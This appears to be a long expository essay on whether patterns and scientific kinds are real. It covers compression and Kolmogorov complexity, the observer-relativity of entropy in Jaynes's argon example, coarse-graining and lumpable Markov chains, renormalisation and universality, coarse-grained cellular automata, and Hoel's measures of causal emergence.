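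In later work, Creţu treats membership of a kind as relative to scale and open to revision. For example, a walker among quaking aspens sees hundreds of trees, but they may all have grown from one root system and be genetically identical. A forester who wants to know how much timber a storm will bring down should count trunks, while a geneticist studying inherited resistance to disease should count root systems.

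### Are there too many patterns?

One objection is that this test makes almost everything real. Dennett's "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, is as well defined as the Earth's centre of gravity. He replies that a centre of gravity helps scientists represent real forces, while the sock centre is useless to them. Ladyman and Ross's conditions explain why, since knowing where the sock centre is doesn't help to predict anything else.

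"Grue" is harder to exclude, because before time t it compresses the gemologist's notebook as well as "green" does. The projectibility condition excludes whichever of the two stops working after t. It defines what makes a pattern real, but we can't use it to recognise one in advance.

Ladyman and Ross accept that many patterns remain even without grue. Their real patterns include tables and chairs, which Creţu thinks should not have the same status as positrons. But Ladyman and Ross do rank patterns by how widely observers could measure them. Observers could measure electrons almost anywhere in the universe, but giant pandas in only a few places. Ladyman and Ross reserve the term "natural kind" for patterns that rank highly.

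Ranking kinds by the number of places where they exist is questionable. Einsteinium exists in fewer places than pandas do, yet hardly anyone would call it less of a natural kind. Ladyman and Ross could instead count the places where einsteinium could exist, but they would then need to do the same for pandas.

### Does compression depend on the language?

A description may be short in one language and long in another. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov defined the complexity of some data as the length of the shortest program that produces them on a given general-purpose computer. If U and V are two such computers, then for any data x:

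K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The constant c is the length of a translator program that lets U run programs written for V. It doesn't depend on x, because the same translator works for all data. A similar limit holds in the other direction, so changing the language can change the complexity by at most a fixed amount.

For small data sets, that amount can matter a lot. Bar code saves 77 bits in frame E, before counting the rule. If stating the rule takes 100 bits in some language, the saving disappears. With nine million dots and the same noise, the saving would be about 770,000 bits, and an extra hundred would hardly matter. So the objection is strong for a single frame, but much weaker for patterns that scientists have observed millions of times.

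The dependence on the choice of language doesn't disappear completely, because c can be as large as we like. For any finite data set, someone who has seen the data can invent a language in which one symbol stands for the whole set. Dennett considers giving each frame a name and replies that a system able to name every possible frame would need names as long as the bit map. But such a system can still give one favoured frame a short name if it gives other frames longer ones.

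A better reply is to choose the language before looking at the data. There are few short descriptions, so fewer than one in 1,024 of all possible frames can have descriptions more than ten bits shorter than the bit map. A large saving in a language chosen beforehand is therefore unlikely to be an accident. Triangulation also helps, because a pattern that appears in several independent kinds of measurement probably doesn't come from how one of them was encoded.

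Martínez and a colleague try to improve the test. Martínez uses conditional complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the data when some other information is given. This lets us check whether a pattern still shortens the program once we know the other patterns. But the measure still depends on language, because programs have to be written in one.

*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) raises a different problem for Dennett, who treats simple high-level models as compressed versions of detailed data. Boyle's law, the engineer's rule relating a gas's pressure to its volume, is very short. But nobody can work out from it where the molecules are, so it hardly shortens a complete description of the gas.

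Ladyman accepts that scientific patterns usually lose information, unlike those in the Game of Life. On his account, Boyle's law is real because it predicts pressures approximately while leaving out almost everything else about the molecules. This seems right, but we now have to say which facts a description must preserve before we can test whether it is compact.

The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* suggests describing the process that produces the data instead of one particular series. A series of a thousand coin tosses is usually impossible to compress, but a fair coin is easy to describe. One method builds the smallest model that predicts a process as well as its past data allow. This avoids listing every chance outcome, but the model still depends on what the observer records. If she records only where the coins land, her model will not include heads or tails.

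### What are the patterns made of?

Some patterns need objects, such as the dots in a bar code or the cells in a glider. But Creţu quotes Ladyman and Ross as saying that "[t]here are no things" and that structure is all there is. She objects that classification depends on likeness and difference, which require objects to compare. For example, a botanist has to pick out individual trees before she can notice that their leaves have the same shape.

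Ladyman and Ross can reply that the trees are also patterns. Each one persists while its cells die and its molecules change, much as a glider persists while different grid cells turn on and off. The botanist still has objects to compare, but they don't have to be fundamental. Creţu accepts that a reply like this may suit physics, where all members of a kind can be identical, but she doubts that it works for botany, where differences between individual specimens matter.

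However, instances of the same pattern can also differ from one another. Frames A and C both contain a bar code with 25 per cent noise, but the noise affects different dots. Similarly, two oaks can share a pattern of growth and differ in every branch. The reply therefore seems adequate for botany, as long as each pattern consists of something at a smaller scale.

Nobody knows whether the series of smaller scales ever ends in nature. In the Game of Life it ends with cells, so that example can't show that patterns could exist without anything else underneath them. Botanists can still sort trees without knowing whether nature has a smallest scale, and chemists had classified most of the elements before physicists discovered the electron.

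## Do temperature and entropy belong to the gas or to its description?

A jar of gas is the standard example of a system that every capable observer should describe in the same way. Once the gas has settled, a few numbers such as its volume, temperature and pressure can predict almost everything an engineer can measure. Researchers who expect very different learners to arrive at the same concepts often start from this case. If even these variables turned out to reflect human choices, messier categories such as species would be more likely to reflect them too.

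### Counting microstates

In the 1870s, the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann connected entropy with the number of microstates in a macrostate. In modern notation:

S = k log W

W is the number of microstates in the system's macrostate, log is the natural logarithm, and k is a constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin (J/K). For a pair of dice, "total seven" therefore has an entropy of k log 6, and "total two" has an entropy of zero because it has only one microstate.

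A molecule's position and velocity can vary continuously, so every macrostate of a gas contains infinitely many microstates. Physicists therefore divide the space of possible microstates into equal cells and count the cells. Classical mechanics doesn't say how big the cells should be. If one physicist's cells are a thousand times smaller than another's, she counts a thousand times as many in every macrostate, and all her entropies are higher by k log 1000. But the differences between entropies stay the same:

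k log(1000 W₂) − k log(1000 W₁) = k log W₂ − k log W₁

Suppose the nitrogen in the one-litre jar expands into an empty jar of the same size. Each of the N molecules now has twice as much room, so W grows by a factor of 2ᴺ and the entropy rises by Nk log 2, or about 0.24 J/K. Both physicists get this answer. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues, 2019) adds that the arbitrary constant disappears in quantum mechanics.

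This argument assumes a fixed number of molecules, because the amount added can depend on that number. The original definition of entropy adds up heat divided by temperature for a fixed amount of gas. The physicist Edwin Jaynes (1992) points out in *The Gibbs Paradox* that this definition leaves a function of the number of molecules undetermined. Chemists need that function to predict, for example, the pressure of the vapour above a liquid.

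A physicist also has to decide which microstates belong to the same macrostate. Goldstein and colleagues group microstates that "look macroscopically the same", and concede that this phrase has no unique precise meaning. In a large system, though, this vagueness hardly affects the entropy. If one physicist's macrostates were larger than another's by a factor of one followed by a million zeros, the entropies they calculated would differ by 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ J/K, compared with a total of about 8 J/K for the jar.

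Changing the macrovariables, the quantities that define the macrostates, can have a much larger effect. It can change W by a factor like 2ᴺ for some macrostates but not others, which also changes the entropy differences between them.

### Two kinds of argon

Jaynes imagines that argon comes in two varieties, A1 and A2, which behave identically in every experiment that chemists can do today. A container has a partition across the middle, with half a mole of A1 on the left and half a mole of A2 on the right, at the same temperature and pressure. (A mole is 6.02 × 10²³ atoms.) Someone removes the partition, and the gases mix.

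*Is Thermodynamics Subjective?* (Robertson and Prunkl, 2023) describes a similar case with two experimenters, Alice and Bob. Bob cannot separate the gases. He has a mole of argon at the same temperature and pressure before and after removing the partition, and he can restore the original state, as he defines it, by putting the partition back, so for him the entropy has not changed.

Alice has two special materials. One lets A2 through but blocks A1, and the other does the reverse. For her, each gas has expanded from half of the container to all of it:

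ΔS = ½R ln 2 + ½R ln 2 = R ln 2 ≈ 5.76 J/K

Here R is k times the number of atoms in a mole, or 8.31 J/K.

Alice can use her figure to calculate how much work she could have obtained by mixing the gases more carefully. She would first place two pistons beside the partition, one made of each material, and then remove the partition. A1 can't pass through the first piston, so it pushes that piston to the right, while A2 passes through and presses equally on both sides. A2 pushes the second piston to the left in the same way. If the pistons move slowly and heat flows in to keep the gas at 300 K (27 °C), each piston provides about 0.86 kilojoules of work. The total is the temperature times the entropy change, or about 1.7 kilojoules, enough to lift a 70-kilogram person two and a half metres.

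If Bob watches this, he sees heat from the surroundings turn entirely into work while the argon ends up as it began. That would violate the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the total entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. Alice sees no violation, because the argon gains the 5.76 J/K that the surroundings lose. But someone who knew that A2 was itself a mixture could fool Alice in the same way. Jaynes therefore restates the second law to say that nobody can reproducibly reduce entropy by manipulating only the macrovariables that define it.

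Alice and Bob can correctly assign different entropies to the same gas because they put its one microstate into two different macrostates. Bob's figure of zero correctly predicts every experiment that doesn't use the special pistons, and Alice can also use it for those experiments. Jaynes notes that the discovery of isotopes nearly made his story true and caused confusion in textbooks about whether to count the entropy of mixing them.

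The rise in entropy does not depend on how similar the gases are. Mixing half a mole of argon with half a mole of helium also gives 5.76 J/K, and so does mixing the same amounts of two almost indistinguishable gases. But mixing two samples of the same gas gives zero. This drop makes sense if the entropy depends on whether an experimenter can separate the gases, rather than on how physically different they are.

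Jaynes concluded that entropy is "anthropomorphic" and represents human information. His example supports a slightly different conclusion, because information alone would not give Alice any work. If she knew about the two varieties but had no pistons, she could extract no more work than Bob. If she wrongly believed that two samples of A1 were different gases, she would expect 1.7 kilojoules of work, but her pistons would not move.

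### Why the exact entropy never rises

The American physicist J. Willard Gibbs defined entropy for a probability distribution over microstates. If microstate i has probability pᵢ, then:

S = −k Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

For a continuous system, an integral replaces the sum. If all W microstates in a macrostate are equally likely, each has probability 1/W and the formula gives k log W. Gibbs's and Boltzmann's entropies therefore nearly agree for a large system in equilibrium.

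Away from equilibrium, we need to know what the probabilities represent. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a gas has a definite microstate, even if nobody knows it, but has no probability distribution of its own. They reject the view that the probabilities measure an observer's ignorance, and *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) likewise calls the subjective interpretation of thermodynamic entropy a fallacy. The philosopher David Albert asked why our ignorance would make milk dissolve in coffee. Boltzmann's entropy avoids this problem because it depends on the actual microstate, but *Quantum statistical mechanics from a Bohmian perspective* (2023) objects that it still contains a subjective element, the choice of how to group microstates into macrostates.

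Gibbs's entropy also has the awkward property that it never changes for an isolated system. Under the laws of mechanics, each microstate evolves into exactly one later microstate and no two merge, so the probabilities move between microstates but keep their values. For a continuous system, this follows from Liouville's theorem, by which a set of microstates keeps its volume as it changes shape. McGlynn (2025) lists the constant entropy among the parts of Gibbs's approach that still cause problems for students and teachers.

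Gibbs compared the process to a drop of ink in a glass of water. The ink spreads into ever finer threads until the water looks uniformly blue, but the volume of ink stays the same. We can describe the uniform blue by dividing the space of microstates into cells and averaging the probabilities within each cell. The entropy of this coarse-grained distribution can rise.

For example, a system might have 16 microstates, divided into four cells with four positions each. At every step, the system moves from position b in cell a to position a in cell b. It starts in cell 1, with an equal chance of being at each position. After one step, there are still four possible microstates, but each is in a different cell.

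| | Exact distribution | Exact entropy | Coarse-grained distribution | Coarse-grained entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 microstates in cell 1 | 2 bits | 4 microstates in cell 1 | 2 bits |
| After one step | 1 microstate in each cell | 2 bits | all 16 microstates | 4 bits |
| After two steps | 4 microstates in cell 1 | 2 bits | 4 microstates in cell 1 | 2 bits |

The exact entropy stays at two bits throughout. The coarse-grained entropy rises to four because averaging discards information about which position in each cell is occupied.

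Critics conclude that the rise in entropy is an artefact of how the gas is described. Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, separates their complaint into two objections. One is that the rise is an illusion, since entropy goes up only because coarse-graining repeatedly replaces the correct distribution with a distorted one. The other is that the rise is anthropocentric, since people choose the size of the coarse-graining cells, which no law of physics determines.

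### Which coarse-grainings the dynamics supports

The usual defence of coarse-graining is that our instruments can't detect anything smaller than the cells. Robertson thinks this defence invites both objections, since it suggests that the rise in entropy would disappear if we had better instruments. She adds that physicists don't check the resolution of their instruments before choosing a coarse-graining, and that some coarse-grainings that match what we can observe don't lead to any useful law.

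She proposes instead to choose a coarse-graining with what she calls autonomous dynamics, meaning that its quantities change in a way that doesn't depend on the discarded details. Not every coarse-graining has such dynamics. For example, you could calculate the centre of mass of everyone in Cambridge, but to predict where it will be in an hour, you would probably have to track each person and calculate it again.

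We can test whether a coarse-graining works by comparing two ways of predicting the future. We can average after every short step, or follow the exact distribution and average only once, at the end. If the results match, the discarded details made no difference. In the 16-state system, the results match after one step but not after two. If we averaged after every step, we would predict that the system stays spread over all four cells, but the system returns to cell 1.

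Robertson replies to the first objection that, for many real systems, the two methods agree for a very long time. If we follow the exact distribution of a gas and average it only at noon, we still find a higher coarse-grained entropy than at eleven, so repeated averaging can't be what causes the rise. She replies to the second objection that people aren't free to choose any cells they like, because only some choices give autonomous dynamics.

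Wallace (2021), in *Probability and Irreversibility in Modern Statistical Mechanics*, argues that the irreversibility in the Boltzmann equation for a dilute gas comes from an assumption about how molecules were correlated at the start. Physicists want to predict the probability that a randomly chosen molecule has a given position and velocity. The exact equation for this also involves correlations between pairs of molecules, the equation for pairs involves triples, and so on up to the whole gas. In a dilute gas, physicists assume that correlations among three molecules are negligible, which leaves two equations they can solve together. The result is an equation for single molecules with one extra term that depends on the initial correlations between pairs. If physicists assume they can drop that term, they get the Boltzmann equation, which describes gases spreading out and never gathering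 together. Wallace attributes the irreversibility to this last assumption because every earlier step treats both directions of time alike.

Physicists can test such equations by experiment, and Wallace notes that they derived many of them from the microscopic laws first. Using similar reasoning about molecular collisions, James Clerk Maxwell calculated in 1860 that the viscosity of a gas should not depend on its density. This surprised him, but his own experiments later confirmed it over a wide range. te Vrugt (2021) also takes the quantitative success of these methods as a reason to think coarse-graining has some value, despite the philosophical objections.

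The methods fail when discarded details matter later. In the spin-echo experiment, which Erwin Hahn reported in 1950, atomic nuclei in a magnetic field start out spinning in step and gradually fall out of step until they seem disordered. A radio pulse then brings them back into step, and they emit a signal. A description that discarded the correlations between the nuclei would not predict this echo. Some critics have rejected coarse-graining altogether because of this result. Robertson replies that the echo shows only that this coarse-graining was unsuitable for this system.

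Her reply is reasonable, but it makes the choice of coarse-graining depend on the initial state as well as the laws. It also leaves the direction of time unexplained. The same method applied backwards gives the false result that entropy was higher yesterday. Robertson acknowledges that physicists add the asymmetry by hand, and that some philosophers trace it to the state of the early universe. If those philosophers are right, the asymmetry depends on a fact about the universe that no observer chose.

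### Temperature in molecules and in light

Temperature depends less than entropy on the choice of macrovariables. If we add a little energy to a system without changing its volume or contents, its temperature T is given by:

1/T = (increase in entropy) ÷ (energy added)

A constant added to every entropy has no effect on this ratio, so the size of the cells doesn't matter. In Jaynes's example, the choice between Alice's and Bob's macrovariables doesn't matter either. For Alice, the separated gases have 5.76 J/K less entropy than the mixture at any temperature. The entropy therefore rises by the same amount per joule for her as for Bob, and both their thermometers read 300 K.

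In the jar of nitrogen, the average kinetic energy of a molecule's motion through space is 1.5 kT, so the common textbook description of temperature as the average kinetic energy of molecules works there. But an oven with all the air pumped out also has a temperature, because its walls fill it with radiation, which is made of massless particles of light. At 300 K, the molecules in a litre of nitrogen at ordinary pressure have about 150 joules of kinetic energy from their motion through space, while the radiation in a litre of empty space has about six billionths of a joule. Doubling the absolute temperature doubles the first figure and multiplies the second by sixteen.

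In 1992 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim used jade, a name shared by two different minerals, to argue that categories with very different physical realisations are poor candidates for scientific kinds. We can't infer the density of one mineral from that of the other, and likewise we can't infer the energy of radiation from that of nitrogen at the same temperature.

But temperature supports other inferences across all its realisations, and we can explain why. Suppose one joule passes from a body at 400 K to a body at 300 K. The first loses 1/400 J/K of entropy and the second gains 1/300 J/K, so the total rises by about 0.0008 J/K. If the joule went the other way, the total would fall by the same amount. Heat therefore flows from the hotter body to the colder one until their temperatures are equal, whether the bodies consist of molecules or radiation. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why two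 minerals that look alike should have the same density.

The thesis *Reductive Aspects of Thermal Physics* takes this approach. It defines temperature, energy and entropy by their roles in the laws of thermodynamics, and then looks for quantities in statistical mechanics that fill those roles. On this view, the variety of systems that have a temperature is evidence that temperature is a natural kind, since one law about heat flow covers systems that have little else in common. An essentialist who requires a shared microscopic structure would exclude temperature and viscosity, but a physicist could not then say what nitrogen and radiation share when no heat flows between them.

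This makes temperature a good candidate for a natural quantity, but it doesn't make "things at 300 K" a natural kind. We can infer little else about a thing from knowing that its temperature is 300 K or that its mass is one kilogram.

Temperature also depends on the scale of description. A single molecule in the jar has kinetic energy but no temperature of its own, and a gas that is still settling down may not have a single temperature. The timescale matters too. In 1951, Edward Purcell and Robert Pound put the nuclear spins in a lithium fluoride crystal at a different temperature from the rest of the crystal. The two temperatures lasted for minutes because the spins reached equilibrium with one another in a fraction of a second but took minutes to reach it with the rest of the crystal.

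### What depends on the available operations

Wallace observes that thermodynamics is mostly about transitions between equilibrium states, and a system in equilibrium stays there unless something intervenes. Thermodynamic predictions therefore have to specify which interventions are possible. Alice's list of interventions includes two special pistons and Bob's does not, so they assign different entropy changes to the same mixing. Given a list, the entropy change doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Bob can agree that the entropy of mixing is 5.76 J/K with the pistons, even if he doesn't own them. The interventions needn't be human, since a machine could operate the pistons.

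Robertson and Prunkl compare this to special relativity, where observers moving at different speeds measure different times between two events but agree on what an observer moving at a given speed would measure. They conclude that entropy is relative to the available resources, and perhaps less fundamental for that reason, but still objective. The comparison isn't perfect, because observers in relativity don't know more than others just by moving at a different speed. Alice can work out Bob's figure by ignoring the difference between the gases, but Bob can't work out Alice's until he learns that the gases differ.

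In *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational* (2026), Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier also reject the choice between "subjective" and "objective" as too coarse. They distinguish dependence on what someone knows from dependence on the means available and from other relations. This distinction is useful in Jaynes's example, where he moved from what Alice can do to what she knows, although only what she can do determines how much work she gets.

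Maxwell thought the second law might depend on our abilities. He imagined a tiny being, now known as Maxwell's demon, that opens and closes a door between two chambers of gas, letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. One chamber would become hotter and the other colder without any work. Maxwell thought that only our clumsiness in handling single molecules stops us from doing the same.

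People can now manipulate single molecules, but this hasn't increased the maximum efficiency of engines. An engine working between 600 K and 300 K can still turn at most half the heat it takes in into work. One explanation is Landauer's principle, which says that resetting one bit of memory raises entropy by at least k ln 2. A demon that records each molecule's speed must eventually clear its memory, which would cancel what it gained. Philosophers such as John Norton dispute the proofs of this principle. Robertson and Prunkl still think there are good reasons to rule out a demon that could run a more efficient engine, whichever explanation is correct.

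## Which groupings of microscopic states have laws of their own?

Robertson's defence of coarse-graining depends on whether the coarse quantities change independently of the discarded details. Physicists can usually show this for a gas only approximately and with extra assumptions, but anyone can check it exactly for a system with a few states by adding a few numbers.

### Lumpable chains

A Markov chain is a system that moves at random between states, where the chance of each move depends only on the present state. Suppose a chain has four states, with these chances of moving at each step:

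| | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| From 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| From 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| From 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

An observer who can't tell state 1 from state 2, or state 3 from state 4, sees only two groups. The chance of being in {1, 2} at the next step is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 from state 1 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 from state 2. From state 3 or state 4, it is 0.1. The groups therefore have a law of their own, which the observer can use without knowing the system's exact state. The law also works for later steps. A system now in {1, 2} has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66 of being there two steps later, and the full table gives the same figure for both starting states.

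Another observer might group the states as {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The chance of staying in {1, 3} is 0.7 from state 1 but 0.4 from state 3, so knowing only that the system is in {1, 3} is not enough to determine the chance of what happens next. This observer could predict better by remembering earlier moves, since they give clues about the hidden state.

A Markov chain is lumpable for a given grouping if all the states in a group have the same chance of moving to any given other group. *Coalescence in Markov chains* (2025) credits John Kemeny and Laurie Snell with the idea and with the proof that this condition is necessary and sufficient. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) gives an equivalent definition, in which the groups must themselves form a Markov chain with the same chances of moving between groups wherever the system starts. This is stricter than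 Robertson's requirement, which only has to hold for the initial states that real systems have.

The grouped states don't have to behave identically. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) describes a weather model in which rain and snow are equally likely to turn to sun, so "bad weather" follows a law of its own. It would still do so even if snow usually led to more snow and rain to more rain.

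Four states can be grouped in fifteen ways. Two are trivial, because they keep every state separate or put them all together, and of the other thirteen only the grouping {1, 2} and {3, 4} passes the test. Watanabe's theorem gave every possible class equal standing, but the chances of moving between states can favour one grouping, whatever the observer wants. But someone still had to choose the four states. Lawful groupings are also hard to find in larger systems. Eight states have 4,140 groupings and twenty have more than 50 trillion, so, as *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) points out, trying them all soon becomes impractical.

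### Two bits and a tie

More than one grouping can have laws of its own. For example, suppose two bits flip independently, the first with probability 0.1 at each step and the second with probability 0.3. The pair has four states: 00, 01, 10 and 11.

Grouping these states by either bit is lawful. An observer who records only whether the bits differ also gets a lawful grouping, because this changes when exactly one bit flips, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34 from every state. Each of the three groupings puts together states that the other two separate, much as isobars are atoms of different elements with the same mass number.

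One way to choose between them is to look for two variables that describe the whole system and flip independently. Only the original pair of bits meets this requirement. The first bit and "the bits differ" both flip when only the first bit flips, which has a chance of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. If they were independent, the chance would be 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.034. The second bit and "the bits differ" both flip with a chance of 0.27, compared with 0.102 if they were independent.

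But suppose the second bit flips with a chance of 0.5. Then "the bits differ" also flips with a chance of 0.5, and it flips together with the first bit with a chance of 0.05, which is 0.1 × 0.5. So the first bit flips independently of "the bits differ", just as it does of the second bit. Swapping the second bit and "the bits differ" leaves every chance in the system unchanged, so nobody could tell from a record of the system, however long, which was the original bit.

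An engineer might try to break the tie by wiring the second bit to a lamp. This works if she already prefers "the lamp is lit" to "the lamp is lit if and only if the first bit is 0". Someone who prefers the latter can restore the tie, just as Goodman's speakers could define "green" in terms of "grue".

### Repeated coarse-graining

Physicists often coarse-grain a system repeatedly to see how its law changes with scale, using a set of methods called the renormalisation group. The simplest example is the one-dimensional Ising chain, which models a magnet as a long row of atoms whose spins point either up or down. A number K measures how strongly neighbouring spins tend to match, compared with the disordering effect of heat. With no outside magnetic field, two neighbours match with probability (1 + tanh K)/2, where tanh K rises from 0 towards 1 as K increases from 0. For K = 1, this probability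 is 0.88.

Now ignore every second spin. Two of the remaining neighbours match if both links between them match or if both mismatch, so for K = 1 the probability is 0.88² + 0.12², or about 0.79. In general, if p = (1 + tanh K)/2, then:

p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + (tanh K)²)/2

This has the same form as the original probability. The remaining spins therefore form another Ising chain, with a new strength K′ given by:

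tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

Starting from K = 1, the first step gives K′ ≈ 0.66. Further steps give these results:

| Distance between remaining spins | K | Chance that neighbours match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.66 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 8 | 0.11 | 56% |
| 16 | 0.01 | 51% |

At large distances the spins look independent, so this model has no permanent magnetism above absolute zero. K = 0 is a fixed point, meaning that further steps leave it unchanged.

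The blocking scheme, or rule for coarse-graining, affects how simple the new law is. A physicist could instead replace each block of three spins with one spin that follows the majority. Up-up-up and up-up-down would both count as "up". But the next block sits beside an up spin in the first case and a down spin in the second, so its probabilities differ between the two cases. The blocks therefore fail the lumpability test as one reads along the chain, and an exact law for them must include interactions between blocks that aren't neighbours.

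### Universality

In two or three dimensions, the Ising model has another fixed point, where the system is on the boundary between magnetic order and disorder. It also describes some systems that aren't magnets. As carbon dioxide approaches 31 °C along the curve where liquid and vapour coexist, their densities become more alike, and at that critical temperature the difference disappears. Close to it, the difference is roughly proportional to:

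(T_c − T)^β

Here T_c is the critical temperature and β is about 0.326. Coming eight times closer to the critical temperature therefore roughly halves the difference in density. Xenon has a critical temperature of about 17 °C but the same β. Magnets whose atomic spins can point only along one axis also have this β, with the strength of magnetisation in place of the difference in density.

Physicists call this agreement universality. The renormalisation group explains it by showing that most microscopic differences between these systems have less effect at larger scales, so their laws approach the same fixed point. Critical exponents such as β depend on how laws behave near that point. Systems with short-range interactions typically share exponents if they have the same number of dimensions and the same symmetry. In two dimensions, the Ising model's β is 0.125.

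The values of K after each step and the position of the fixed point depend on the blocking scheme. The critical temperature doesn't depend on the scheme, but it differs between substances. The exponents are the same for every scheme and for all substances in the same class. One exponent, ν, describes how quickly the distance over which spins are correlated grows near the critical temperature. In the two-dimensional Ising model, a suitable scheme with blocks two spins wide doubles a small departure from the fixed point at each step, while one with blocks three spins wide triples it. This exponent is the logarithm of the block width divided by the logarithm of the growth factor, so both schemes give exactly 1.

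Approximate calculations can give exponents that vary with the scheme, and some schemes don't work at all. Ignoring some of the spins is exact in one dimension, but in two dimensions it never reaches the required fixed point. In an antiferromagnet, neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions, so averaging over blocks two spins wide cancels the order that a physicist wants to study.

Two facts count against the sceptical view that universality depends on human choices. An unsuitable blocking scheme normally gives no exponent, rather than a rival one that works equally well. And experimenters measure the density of xenon without using a blocking scheme, so their result gives physicists a reason to trust a scheme that predicts it.

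### Coarse-graining 256 automata

Physicists can rarely search every coarse-graining of a real material, but they can search many coarse-grainings of a cellular automaton, such as the Game of Life, which is a grid of cells that all follow one rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, studied automata with a single row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a colour to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

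Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of N cells and gave each possible block a new colour. They required that, for every starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then recolouring the blocks should give the same result as recolouring the blocks first and then running a new rule for one step. Robertson makes the same kind of comparison for gases, but doesn't require the results to match exactly.

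Israeli and Goldenfeld found such coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of these with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. They suspect that they lacked the computing power to find coarse-grainings for these 16.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but its coarse law can be much simpler. If each block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a black block stays black only if both its neighbours are black. Large black regions therefore shrink at a steady rate, which is predictable without tracking the irregular patterns around them. The coarse law doesn't describe smaller patterns. Changing a few cells inside a white block can affect more and more of the original row over time while leaving the coarse row unchanged.

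Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which a black cell represents a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. A block of two cells can contain zero, one or two cars, and these three densities also follow a law of their own. They mostly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams, which are categories a traffic engineer might have chosen anyway.

Not every lawful grouping is useful. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no general method can predict everything it will do. One pattern of five cells can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. If an observer colours blocks with that pattern black and all others white, the coarse row turns white after one step and stays white. This law always holds, but it predicts almost nothing of interest.

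With blocks of two cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could coarse-grain about a third of the 256 rules to just two colours. Each block has four possible patterns, so for comparison they tried random four-colour rules, and only about one in 16 million worked. The block rules probably succeed more often because they come from repeating a simple local rule, which gives them far more structure than arbitrary rules have. From this and further numerical tests, Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that almost all automata have lawful coarse-grainings at large enough scales.

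They also ask whether the system or the observer determines the coarse-graining, and answer that "it is both". The system determines which coarse-grainings are lawful, and the observer chooses among them. This supports the pluralist's claim that interests can select a real grouping without creating it. It doesn't help a monist, since the same automaton can have several lawful coarse-grainings.

### Does a coarse description add causes?

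The useless grouping of rule 110 can pass this test, so passing it doesn't show that a lawful description is worth having. In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed comparing descriptions by their effective information, a measure that Tononi and Olaf Sporns had introduced in 2003. To calculate Hoel's version, we imagine putting a system into each of its states equally often and find the mutual information between its state and its next state.

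*Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (Dewhurst, 2020) uses Hoel's example of a system with eight states. Each of the first seven leads at random to any of those seven, while the eighth always leads to itself. The effective information is about 0.54 bits of a possible three. If we treat the first seven states as one, each of the two resulting states always leads to itself, and the effective information rises to one bit. Hoel and his colleagues called such an increase causal emergence. They looked for the grouping with the highest effective information and regarded it as the scale at which causes are strongest.

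However, *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes that this search doesn't check whether the chosen grouping has a law of its own. A chain with three states shows what can go wrong:

| | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| From 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| From 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the theory, combining states 1 and 2 is better than keeping them separate because it raises the effective information from 0.74 to 0.76 bits. But state 1 moves to state 3 with probability 0.2, and state 2 never does. The combined description uses the average, 0.1, which is wrong for both. Later versions by other researchers also require the coarse states to predict the detailed states accurately enough.

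Hoel has since revised the theory himself. In *Now published*, Hoel says that he had seen flaws in the original mathematics, and that effective information in particular had left some people unconvinced. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel first discards coarse-grainings that are inconsistent with the detailed dynamics. He then scores the rest by two properties. Determinism is high when each state has few possible effects, and degeneracy is high when many states have the same effects. For a system with n states:

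determinism = 1 − H(next | present)/log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(next)/log₂ n

H(next) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the next state, and H(next | present) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the present state. The score is determinism minus degeneracy. Hoel bases determinism and degeneracy on whether a cause is sufficient and necessary for its effect, and many existing measures of causation use the same two ideas. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) tested a dozen such measures and found that all of them could be higher for a coarse description than for a detailed one.

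The new score detects emergence in some cases where the old one did not. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and the system moves at random within its group but never leaves it. The effective information is one bit for both the eight states and the two groups, so there is no emergence under the original theory. The new score is one third for the states and one for the groups, a gain of two thirds.

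The revised theory also allows several scales to matter at once. Hoel follows a sequence of increasingly coarse groupings and measures how much each adds to the score. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extend this to every possible grouping and keep only those that score higher than all the finer groupings beneath them. In one example, a system has a starting state, two states that form a cycle and two final states. Only five of its 52 possible groupings remain, and the one that adds the most to the score divides the states into start, cycle and end.

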